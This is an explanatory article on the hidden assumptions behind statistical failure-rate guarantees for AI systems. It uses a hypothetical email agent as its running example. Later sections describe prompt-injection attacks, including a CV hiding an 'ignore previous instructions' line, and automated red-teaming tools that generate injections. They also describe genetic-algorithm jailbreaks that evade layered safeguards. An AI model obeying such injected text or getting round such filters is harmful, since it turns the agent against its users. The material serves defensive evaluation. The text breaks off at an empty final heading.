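# Hidden assumptions in statistical guarantees under adaptive adversaries and distribution shift

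## What a statistical guarantee claims and what it assumes

A statistical guarantee about an AI system is a claim, made with a given level of confidence, that the system's failure rate stays below a given bound if certain assumptions about sampling hold. Developers and auditors rely on such guarantees because they cannot check everything a system might do. They test a sample and infer the rest. The mathematics of this inference has long been well understood, but it depends on assumptions about the world that new conditions or a persistent attacker can make false without changing the test results.

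A hypothetical company builds an agent to handle its incoming email. The agent is a language model with access to tools. It reads and files each message, drafts a reply, and can look up documents or forward attachments. Before launch, the company tests the agent on 1,000 emails that were not used to design it (a held-out test set), and a reviewer marks each result as a pass or a failure. All 1,000 pass. The company then switches the agent on, and it receives a 1,001st email.

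Logically, the test record implies nothing about that email, because it covers only 1,000 other emails. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The agent's benchmark accuracy is 100%, but its generalized accuracy is unknown. NIST found that error bars are wider for generalized accuracy because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not across the wider population.

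### From 1,000 emails to the next one

To draw conclusions about the next email from the test, the company needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is that all the emails are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every email, past or future, comes from the same probability distribution P over possible emails. "Independent" means that no email affects the chances of any other. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) starts from this assumption. In each round, an input comes from a fixed deployment distribution P, the agent runs on it and produces an output that may depend on chance, and a function returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 otherwise.

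Under that assumption, the agent has a single failure rate p, the probability that it fails on a fresh email from P. Each test is then a toss of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability p, and email 1,001 is another toss of the same coin. The company can therefore use the test results to estimate how likely the agent is to fail on that email.

Some guarantees need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. The members of such a sequence are identically distributed but need not be independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

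Draws can be identically distributed without being independent, as when balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding three red balls and seven white ones. The first ball is red with probability 3/10. For someone who has not seen the first ball, the second is also red with probability (3/10)(2/9) + (7/10)(3/9) = 3/10. But if the first ball is known to be red, the probability that the second is red drops to 2/9. The order of the colors still doesn't affect the probability, since red then white has probability (3/10)(7/9) = 7/30 and white then red has probability (7/10)(3/9) = 7/30.

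Now suppose the urn holds 1,001 emails and the agent fails on exactly one of them. After a good shuffle, the bad email is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last, after 1,000 passes, is 1/1,001. For any exchangeable sequence of passes and failures, the probability of 1,000 passes followed by a failure is at most 1/1,001. But once the first 1,000 emails from this urn have passed, only the bad one is left, so the agent will certainly fail on the next email. The 1/1,001 is the chance, before the shuffle, of 1,000 passes followed by a failure, not the chance of failure given that 1,000 emails have already passed.

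Results can be exchangeable even when some kinds of common cause make them dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. If a coin flip decides which of two model versions will handle all 1,001 emails, the results are not independent because they share that flip, but shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

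### Two numbers, and what is random

A guarantee about the email agent includes two numbers that people often confuse, a bound on the failure rate and a confidence level. The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a correct bound over repeated draws of the test data. If the agent passes all 1,000 tests, the standard calculation gives a bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. In symbols, if p is the true failure rate and U is the bound that the company computes from its data, the guarantee is that Pr(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.05.

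The 0.3% is an upper bound on the share of incoming emails that the agent fails on. An agent that handles 10,000 emails a day could fail on 30 of them every day and the bound would still be correct. The 95% refers to how often test sets drawn from P give a correct bound. Suppose a hundred companies have identical agents, with the same true failure rate p, and each company draws its own 1,000 emails from P and computes its own bound. On average, at least 95 of them will get a bound at or above p. The rest will get a bound that is too low because they drew an unusually easy set of emails. No company can tell from its own data which group it belongs to.

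The randomness is in the draw of the test set, so once the company has drawn it and computed 0.3%, that bound is either right or wrong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, attribute this point to Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals and insisted that the 95% applies to a long sequence of intervals, not to any single one. Some people who write about statistics still apply it to a single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, includes a 1999 study that gave, as a correct interpretation, a sentence about where the true value "is likely to reside".

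Li and colleagues use separate symbols for the two numbers. The tolerance ε is the limit they set on the probability that the agent's next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Their rule for when to stop testing guarantees that, when the developer stops, this probability is below ε with probability at least 1 − α. A developer can therefore choose a small ε with a larger α, or the reverse. A lower ε means fewer new kinds of failure in use, while a lower α means less risk that the testing misled the developer.

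The 5% set by α covers only bad luck in sampling. More importantly for the email agent, it doesn't allow for the possibility that the test emails came from the wrong distribution, or that the reviewer missed some failures. Greenland and colleagues write that every statistical method rests on a "complex web of assumptions" about how people collected, analysed and selected the data. They include so-called non-parametric methods, which don't assume a particular shape for the distribution but still need random sampling or randomization. They add that such assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or verify.

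### An average against a universal claim

A formal guarantee has a different logical shape. It is a proof that every behaviour allowed by a stated model of the system satisfies a stated specification. For the email agent the two look like this:

- Statistical: for an email x drawn from P, Pr(the agent fails on x) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − α.
- Formal: for every email x in a set S, the agent's behaviour on x satisfies the specification.

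The statistical claim is an average over emails, weighted by how often each one arrives. An email that arrives once in ten million barely affects the average, even if it makes the agent forward the payroll file to a stranger. The formal claim must hold for every email in S, however rare, so that one email refutes it if it is in S. But a formal claim covers only what its specification states. A developer might prove that the agent's mail tool never sends an attachment outside the company, whatever text an email contains, but the proof would still hold if the agent answered every customer with nonsense.

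*Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a National Science Foundation workshop, gives the proofs about ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft, as an example of the universal kind. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems. According to the report, however, these can miss rare events, rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs, and are "brittle in handling distribution shifts". Worst-case proofs also rest on assumptions about the environment, so both kinds of guarantee are conditional on their premises.

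### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the data the system receives in use. The agent's failure rate is the probability P(x) that an email x arrives times the probability that the agent's response to x is wrong, summed over all possible emails. The failure rate can therefore change after the test if P(x) changes, if the correct response to an email changes, or if the agent's behavior changes.

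The most familiar change is in the inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The email agent would face covariate shift if the company tested it in March and then opened an office in Brazil, where customers write in Portuguese. A related case is label shift, in which the mix of categories changes but each category looks the same as before. This would happen if complaints doubled after a price rise but people worded them much as they always had.

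The correct answers can also change while the mail stays the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. The same customers send the same requests, but some replies that the reviewer would have passed last month now fail.

The agent itself may also respond differently to an identical email. Many companies call a provider's model through an interface (an API), and the provider can change the system behind it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists provider releases, edited prompt templates and updated document collections as changes that can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months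 apart, under the same API model name, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a tiny query every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its response. They found likely changes at several providers, including nine across the 14 endpoints they followed at Fireworks. The method can detect a single step of extra training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may not have affected anyone's failure rate. Still, a company that tested its agent in January can't tell from the model's name alone whether it is running the same agent in June.

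Hodge and colleagues use "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution. To limit the harm when this assumption fails, safety engineers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and make their safety claims only for those conditions.

### When somebody chooses the emails

So far the mail has changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. But anyone who knows the company's address can write to the agent, and some people will tailor their messages to it. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the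 CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

Testers usually assemble a list of known injections and run the agent against them. If they fix the list without regard to the agent's particular defence, it is a static attack set. The share of attacks that succeed is the attack success rate (ASR). If 10 of 500 injections succeed, the ASR is 2%, but that figure depends on the 500 texts, the number of attempts allowed for each, and the rule for what counts as a success. A tester who counts any suspicious draft reply will get a different number from one who counts only attachments sent outside the organisation.

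An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt after learning about the defence or seeing earlier results. If the company blocks every email that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", the filter may do very well against the static list. But David C warns against relying on such filters, since an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways. David C also expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls in the logs may give an early warning. The NSF participants say more generally that AI systems often fail against unseen attacks even when they do well against known ones.

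How much an adaptive attacker can achieve depends on the threat model, the stated list of what the attacker can see, change and spend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. For the email agent, a reasonable threat model might be an outsider who can send up to 10,000 messages, with any text and from any address, and who sees the agent's replies but not its code or instructions. If that outsider also has a copy of the underlying model to practise on, the threat model is different, and the ASR may be very different too.

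### The four premises

The step from 1,000 passes to a 0.3% bound uses four premises about the world.

1. The samples are independent. The calculation multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is legitimate only if one result does not affect another. A thousand emails from the same twelve customers may contain much less information than the number suggests.

2. The scoring is correct. The bound applies to failures as the reviewer marked them. If the reviewer overlooks a quiet data leak, the leak counts as a pass.

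3. Deployment resembles the test. The same P has to generate the test emails and the later ones, and the answer key and the agent have to stay the same as well.

4. Nobody chooses inputs in response to the system. P has to be a distribution that exists apart from the agent's behaviour, as it would be if customers wrote in for their own reasons.

Statisticians can relax some of these assumptions. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution than the deployment tasks, if the tester knows how the two differ, and to cases where the failure labels come partly from an imperfect automatic judge. Both extensions still assume a fixed deployment distribution. The distribution is no longer fixed when an attacker reads the agent's replies and rewrites the next email accordingly, even if the rest of the day's mail looks exactly like the test set.

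## How test samples bound a failure rate

The 0.3% bound on the email agent's failure rate comes from a short calculation that applies only when a system passes every test. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, works for any number of failures, and its proof uses the main sampling assumptions at separate steps.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Let Zᵢ be 1 if the reviewer marks the agent's handling of test email i as a failure, and 0 otherwise. Let p̂ be the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ, which is the share of tests that the agent failed. The company's worry is that p̂ might understate the true failure rate p by some margin ε. According to the inequality,

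Pr(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Scott and Zimmer (2014), in *Hoeffding's Inequality*, prove this for the error rate of a classifier, and the same proof works for the agent:

1. The expected value of p̂ is the average of the expected values of the Zᵢ. If every test email comes from the deployment distribution P, each of these equals p, so the expected value of p̂ is p. This step uses identical distribution.

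2. For any s > 0, the event p − p̂ ≥ ε is the same as the event e^(sΣ(p − Zᵢ)) ≥ e^(snε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its expected value divided by t. The probability is therefore at most e^(−snε) · E[e^(sΣ(p − Zᵢ))]. This step assumes nothing about the emails.

3. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the test results are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values, so E[e^(sΣ(p − Zᵢ))] = ∏ E[e^(s(p − Zᵢ))]. This is the only step that uses independence.

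4. Each p − Zᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of width 1. A lemma of Hoeffding's then limits each factor to at most e^(s²/8). This step needs scores with a known range, which pass/fail marks always have. Losses in dollars might not.

5. The bound is now e^(−snε + ns²/8). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

Hoeffding's theorem doesn't require identical distribution. If each test email came from a different distribution, steps 2 to 5 would still work, with each email's own failure probability in place of p. The inequality would then relate p̂ to the average failure probability of the test emails. That average equals the failure rate in deployment when the test and deployment emails all come from the same distribution. If the company's mail changes after the test, the theorem remains true, but its bound applies only to the failure rate on the old mail.

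Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of test emails the company needs, n = ln(20)/(2ε²). A margin of 1 percentage point at 95% one-sided confidence takes about 15,000 emails. Because the margin is squared, a margin of 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many, or 1.5 million.

With 1,000 tests, the margin is 3.9 points, so a run with no failures gives a bound of 3.9%, far looser than 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it has to hold for every possible value of p, including 50%, where test averages vary most. They vary much less when p is close to zero. Scott and Zimmer point out that some tighter bounds use the variance, but the variance depends on p, which is unknown.

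### The bound after zero failures

The exact bound uses the probabilities of passing and failing directly. An agent with failure rate p passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An agent with a failure rate above U would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. For n = 1,000, U is 0.299%, the bound for the email agent. For n = 300, U is 0.99%.

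Multiplying the n factors uses independence, and using one p for every test and for next month's mail uses identical distribution.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If the agent fails k of n tests, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures. One failure in 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.47%, and two give about 0.63%. So if the reviewer overlooked one data leak among the 1,000 emails, the company should have reported 0.47% instead of 0.3%.

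With zero failures, U is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30. After 60 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that its risk is below 5%. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

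### Choosing among many candidates

Both bounds assume that the company chose its agent before looking at the test data. If it used the same data to choose among candidates, the one it picked may have scored well by luck. Suppose a million spam filters each label 20 emails by tossing a fair coin. The chance that at least one gets all 20 right is about 61%, though every filter will be wrong half the time on new mail.

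Learning theory deals with this problem by bounding the error of every candidate at once. Leslie Valiant introduced the main framework, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. A hypothesis is a rule that labels inputs, and a class H is the set of rules that a learning algorithm can choose from. The algorithm PAC-learns H if, given enough independent examples from a distribution P, it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new inputs from P. This must hold for every P, every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and whichever rule in H is correct. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on P. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in reasonable (polynomial) time.

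For a finite class, the bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, and it doesn't require any rule in H to be perfect. Take one rule, fixed in advance. The chance that its error rate on n examples differs from its true error rate by ε or more, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The union bound, which Diochnos (2020) states in *Tools for Bounding Probabilities*, limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the |H| rules has a misleading score is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

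ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H, including whichever one the company picks, has a true error rate within ε of its error rate on the examples. If the chosen rule made no mistakes on the examples, its true error rate is at most ε.

Suppose the company has a million candidate filters and 10,000 labelled emails, and sets δ at 0.05. Then ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so ε is √(17.5/20,000), or about 3 percentage points. For a single filter chosen in advance, ε would be 1.4 points. Searching through a million filters only about doubles the margin, because ε depends on the number of filters only through its logarithm.

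The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so the filters can be near copies of each other. The emails still have to be independent, because each filter's bound relies on step 3 of Hoeffding's proof. The company also has to fix the class before it sees the data. If an engineer reads the misclassified emails and writes a new filter to catch them, the bound doesn't cover that filter unless it was already in H.

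The formula gives no useful bound for large neural networks. A network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. With 10,000 examples, ε is about 745, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Evaluators avoid this problem by testing the finished network on held-out data, so they check only one fixed rule.

For infinite classes, ln|H| is infinite, so theorists replace it in the bound with a term of roughly d ln(n/d), where d is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider filters that give each email a score and call it spam if the score is above a threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but the VC dimension is only 1. A threshold can put any single email on either side, but given two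 emails with different scores, no threshold can mark the lower one as spam and the higher one as safe. If an attacker can alter the inputs, the VC dimension no longer determines how much data is enough.

Theorists call PAC and VC bounds "distribution-free" because the bounds hold for any distribution P. The company doesn't need to know P or assume that it has a particular shape, but the examples and the future inputs must both come from the same P. Two filters could agree on every English email and disagree on every Portuguese one, and no amount of English training data would distinguish them. If one is right about all the Portuguese mail, the other is wrong about all of it, even though both have the same distribution-free guarantee for English.

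### Failure rates of one in a billion

Even when all the assumptions hold, very low failure rates take an enormous amount of testing. This table gives the approximate number of tests needed at 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, if none fail | Tests for a Hoeffding margin of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
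| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

An agent that handles 10,000 emails a day would need more than 800 years of perfect service to reach 3 billion.

Some industries require failure rates this low. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft. They calculate that even at this rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

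The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission. Assuming a constant chance of failure on each input, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If the chance of failure changed during a mission, the system would need still more testing.

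Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence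 would predict. A company that uses a second language model to check its email agent would need evidence that the two models fail independently before multiplying their failure rates, since both may misread the same message.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no information and sees t₀ hours of operation without a failure. On their model of ignorance, the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t + t₀), so the system has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure. A strong prior belief could make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer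 who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 follow-up to their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap simulation had made very extensive testing feasible, but that the main doubts had moved to whether the simulated environment and the automatic scoring could be trusted. For the email agent, a billion synthetic emails would be easy to generate, but a person who took one minute to check each result would need about 1,900 years. An automatic judge would need an error rate low enough not to hide the failures the test is meant to find.

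They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. How strong a claim an evaluator can support depends on the system and the testing budget. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which many companies could afford.

### A proposed certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical bounds to certify AI systems before deployment, much as regulators certify aircraft. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to manage risk but don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

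Levy and Perl's procedure has two stages. In the first, a public authority fixes a maximum failure probability and an input domain, the range of variation the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In the second, the developer tests the system on random samples from the domain and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. This is an advantage over paperwork that describes a company's safety process but contains no checkable claim about the system.

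The tests use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescaling them if necessary. From the curve, it calculates how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

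By assuming a normal curve, RoMA can estimate failure rates far lower than counting failures in its sample would allow. Suppose 1,000 altered copies give scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. None of the copies crosses the threshold, so counting alone gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, and under a normal curve the chance of crossing it is one in a billion. This estimate is three million times lower than the bound from counting because of the assumed shape of the curve. A sample of 1,000 seldom includes scores much more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a test of fit can't show whether the curve still holds at six.

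Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normally distributed, and that language models' scores often aren't when the alterations are random typing errors. In that case they suggest narrowing the domain or checking every input in it. They also report that RoMA came within 1 percentage point of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks, and within 0.17 points on a language task where the true robustness was about 94%. That accuracy is good for failure rates of a few percent, but an error of 0.17 points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

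Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic braking system, uses the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at their chosen 99% confidence, it is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing that many at a million images per second would take more than 70,000 years. The aviation limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per image, so a camera that takes many images an hour would need a stricter limit for each one. They describe the example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work.

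The certificate applies only within the stated domain, and Levy and Perl say it becomes invalid if deployment conditions differ materially from those tested. It also doesn't cover an adversary who searches for failures, since RoMA treats failures as random events, as aviation does. For the email agent, an authority might set a domain that includes any change of up to five characters in an ordinary message. If one of those changes made the agent leak a file, it would barely affect the certified failure rate, but an attacker who found it could use it every day.

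## Correlated samples, reused test sets and unreliable scoring

The 0.3% bound on the email agent's failure rate can be wrong even if the mail hasn't changed and there is no attacker. The test results may be correlated, an engineer may have tuned the agent on the test emails, or the judge may have missed some failures.

### Fifty scenarios, twenty runs each

Writing 1,000 realistic test emails is slow, so the company might write 50 and run the agent on each one 20 times, which still produces 1,000 results. Runs on the same email can turn out differently because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but their results are correlated. If the agent handles an invoice dispute correctly once, it will probably do so again.

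Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two results from the same scenario. At ρ = 0, a second run is as informative as a new scenario. At ρ = 1, it always repeats the first result. If each result has variance σ², the total of m results from one scenario has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average:

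n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 clean runs in groups of 20, it gives these bounds:

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The formula describes variance, so using it in the zero-failure calculation is an approximation, but at ρ = 0.5 the result is very close to the worst case. Suppose some scenarios never cause a failure and the rest, the bad ones, cause one in about half of their runs, which makes ρ about 0.5. Twenty runs of a bad scenario will almost certainly produce a failure, so a test with no failures means that none of the 50 scenarios was bad. Up to 5.8% of all scenarios could still be bad, and since the agent fails in about half of its runs on those, its overall failure rate could be about 3%.

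Running the same scenarios again adds little information. At ρ = 0.5, 50 scenarios never give more information about the failure rate than 100 independent results, however often the company runs them. If it can do only 1,000 runs, it learns most about the failure rate by using 1,000 different scenarios.

The company can't estimate ρ from a test in which every run passed, because a correlation is a covariance divided by a variance, and here both are zero. It could use an estimate from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed, or it could assume ρ = 1 and count scenarios instead of runs.

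Borrowing a value of ρ is risky because ρ varies between systems. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) repeatedly ran the same automated attack on undefended chatbots, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62 for Vicuna-7B, which complies readily, and 0.30 for Llama-2, which refuses more often. In the email test, those values would give bounds of about 3.8% and 2.0%. The estimate for Llama-2 alone ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, depending on the pair of runs.

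### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Twenty injections with different wording may be correlated if they all rely on the same trick, but this is much harder to see in a test set than the correlation between twenty runs of one email.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where this may have mattered. Developers often attack their own agent with an automated tool (a form of red-teaming), then train the agent to resist the attacks that worked. To test whether a tool that finds more working attacks produces a better defence, the paper compared PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when one succeeds.

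Both tools attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-8B, their success rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. Two of these attacks could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best:

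| Model and training | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only one of the gaps is more than two tasks. That gap, 19 tasks against 11, isn't statistically significant at the 5% level if the results are treated as separate samples of 40. He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks because simpler attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would fail overall.

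They attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks by strategy and to score, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell from early in training onwards. They then built a tool with an extra reward for new strategies. Its score reached about 0.6, and the models trained on its attacks had the fewest hijacked tasks in all four settings. This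 is good evidence that variety matters, but the collections of attacks also differed in size, and nobody has checked the strategy scores against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

The same problem affects a test set. Suppose the company's agent resists 7,000 injections that use only ten different tricks. If the wording never affects whether a trick works, the company has only ten independent results. The 95% upper bound on the share of tricks that work is then about 26%, and even that assumes the ten are a random sample of all possible tricks.

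*AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attack tool, recommends that red teams report what share of known techniques their successful injections cover. That share depends on how the techniques are catalogued, but it is more informative than a raw count of successes. If a vendor advertises thousands of successful test attacks, a buyer can ask how many were essentially the same attack, as Zorz (2026) suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

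### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

Suppose the company puts three filters in front of the agent and each one misses 10% of injections. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of injections get past all three. If every filter misses the same injections, 10% get through and two of the filters add nothing.

For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between their misses, the share that gets past both is

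p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With miss rates of 10% and r = 0.5, this is 5.5%, compared with 1% under independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap among seven safeguards for chatbots. They studied jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful, so their numbers may not carry over to prompt injection. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, two probes that read the model's internal activations, and a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and replies. A genetic algorithm reworked the same 100 harmful requests to get past each safeguard.

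With the guard model excluded, the correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs against Vicuna-7B with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness of their own. They still fail together far more often than independent safeguards would, so a company that relies on them is exposed.

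Comparing safeguards on identical prompts can also mislead. Two of the seven safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their failures had a correlation of 1. That correlation gives no information about how the two mechanisms work, because neither had any effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination. On its own, each of the six other than the guard model let through between 65% and 75% of attacks. Together, the six let through 57%, whereas multiplying their individual rates, as if they were independent, predicts about 14%. Adding the other five to the best one therefore reduced the share of attacks that got through by only about 7 percentage points.

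Adding the guard model cut the rate to 2%, but the guard model alone let through only 3%. The 3% figure depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% got past the guard model, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8 for the bare model.

### Tuning on the test set

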